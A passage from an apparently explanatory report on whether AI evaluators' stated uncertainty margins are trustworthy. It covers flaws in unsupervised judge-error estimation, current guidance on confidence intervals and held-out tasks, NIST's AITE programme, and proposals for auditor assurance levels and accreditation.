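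Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, shows that this method, proposed by Platanios and colleagues, can fail even when the judges don't influence each other. Suppose half of the attempts are real successes, and three judges always pass those but also each independently pass 60% of the failures. Each judge is wrong on 30% of the attempts. Any two are both wrong on 18% of the attempts instead of the 9% that the method assumes, because all their errors are on failed attempts. They agree on 76% of the attempts, and from that the method estimates their error rate at only 14%.

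Corrada-Emmanuel corrects the equations by treating each type of item separately, but argues that no such method can establish the truth without an answer key. Algebra can show that a proposed set of error rates is inconsistent with the observed verdicts. Choosing among the consistent sets requires assumptions, which someone then has to check. The equations also require verdicts on the same transcripts, so five separate success rates like those in the conflict case aren't enough.

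### What standards exist in 2026?

Official guidance now recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, but it includes no test of whether their margins are right. The Network's guide has one sentence on the subject, which recommends "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals" without specifying which to use. The guide covers automated tests and leaves agent evaluations largely to other documents, although it says that many of its practices also apply to agent evaluations.

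The guide's advice on elicitation could prevent one source of false bounds. Evaluators who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they report results for may get a score that is too high, and the usual margin doesn't account for this. The guide therefore recommends reserving 20 to 30% of the tasks for the final test. Testing on fewer tasks widens the margin for claims about similar tasks in general. In the earlier example of a model that always solves 38% of the tasks and never solves the rest, using 25 tasks instead of 100 would double the margin from about 9.5 to 19 points.

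The guide also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This can catch faults in the set-up, but an evaluator who looks for faults only until the scores match will tend to reproduce the developer's errors.

ISED is more specific about margins. It proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, to show how the score might change with a different set of similar questions. For example, a score of 83 out of 100 might have a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. It also proposes that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which would help readers judge whether an evaluator had a reason to understate a margin.

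NIST has announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on secret data with common metrics and scoring. Its first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Participants can submit models or data sets, but the programme doesn't test other evaluators. Its secret data and fixed scoring might also be useful for testing evaluators.

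Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits. The lowest, AAL-1, corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. A high level would make some hidden errors less likely, but it doesn't measure how often an auditor's stated bounds contain the true value.

Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model it on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. It could require proficiency tests, as laboratory accreditation does, but would have to run them often, because even ten tests detect 80% coverage only about a third of the time. At one test a year, an evaluator would need a decade to complete ten.
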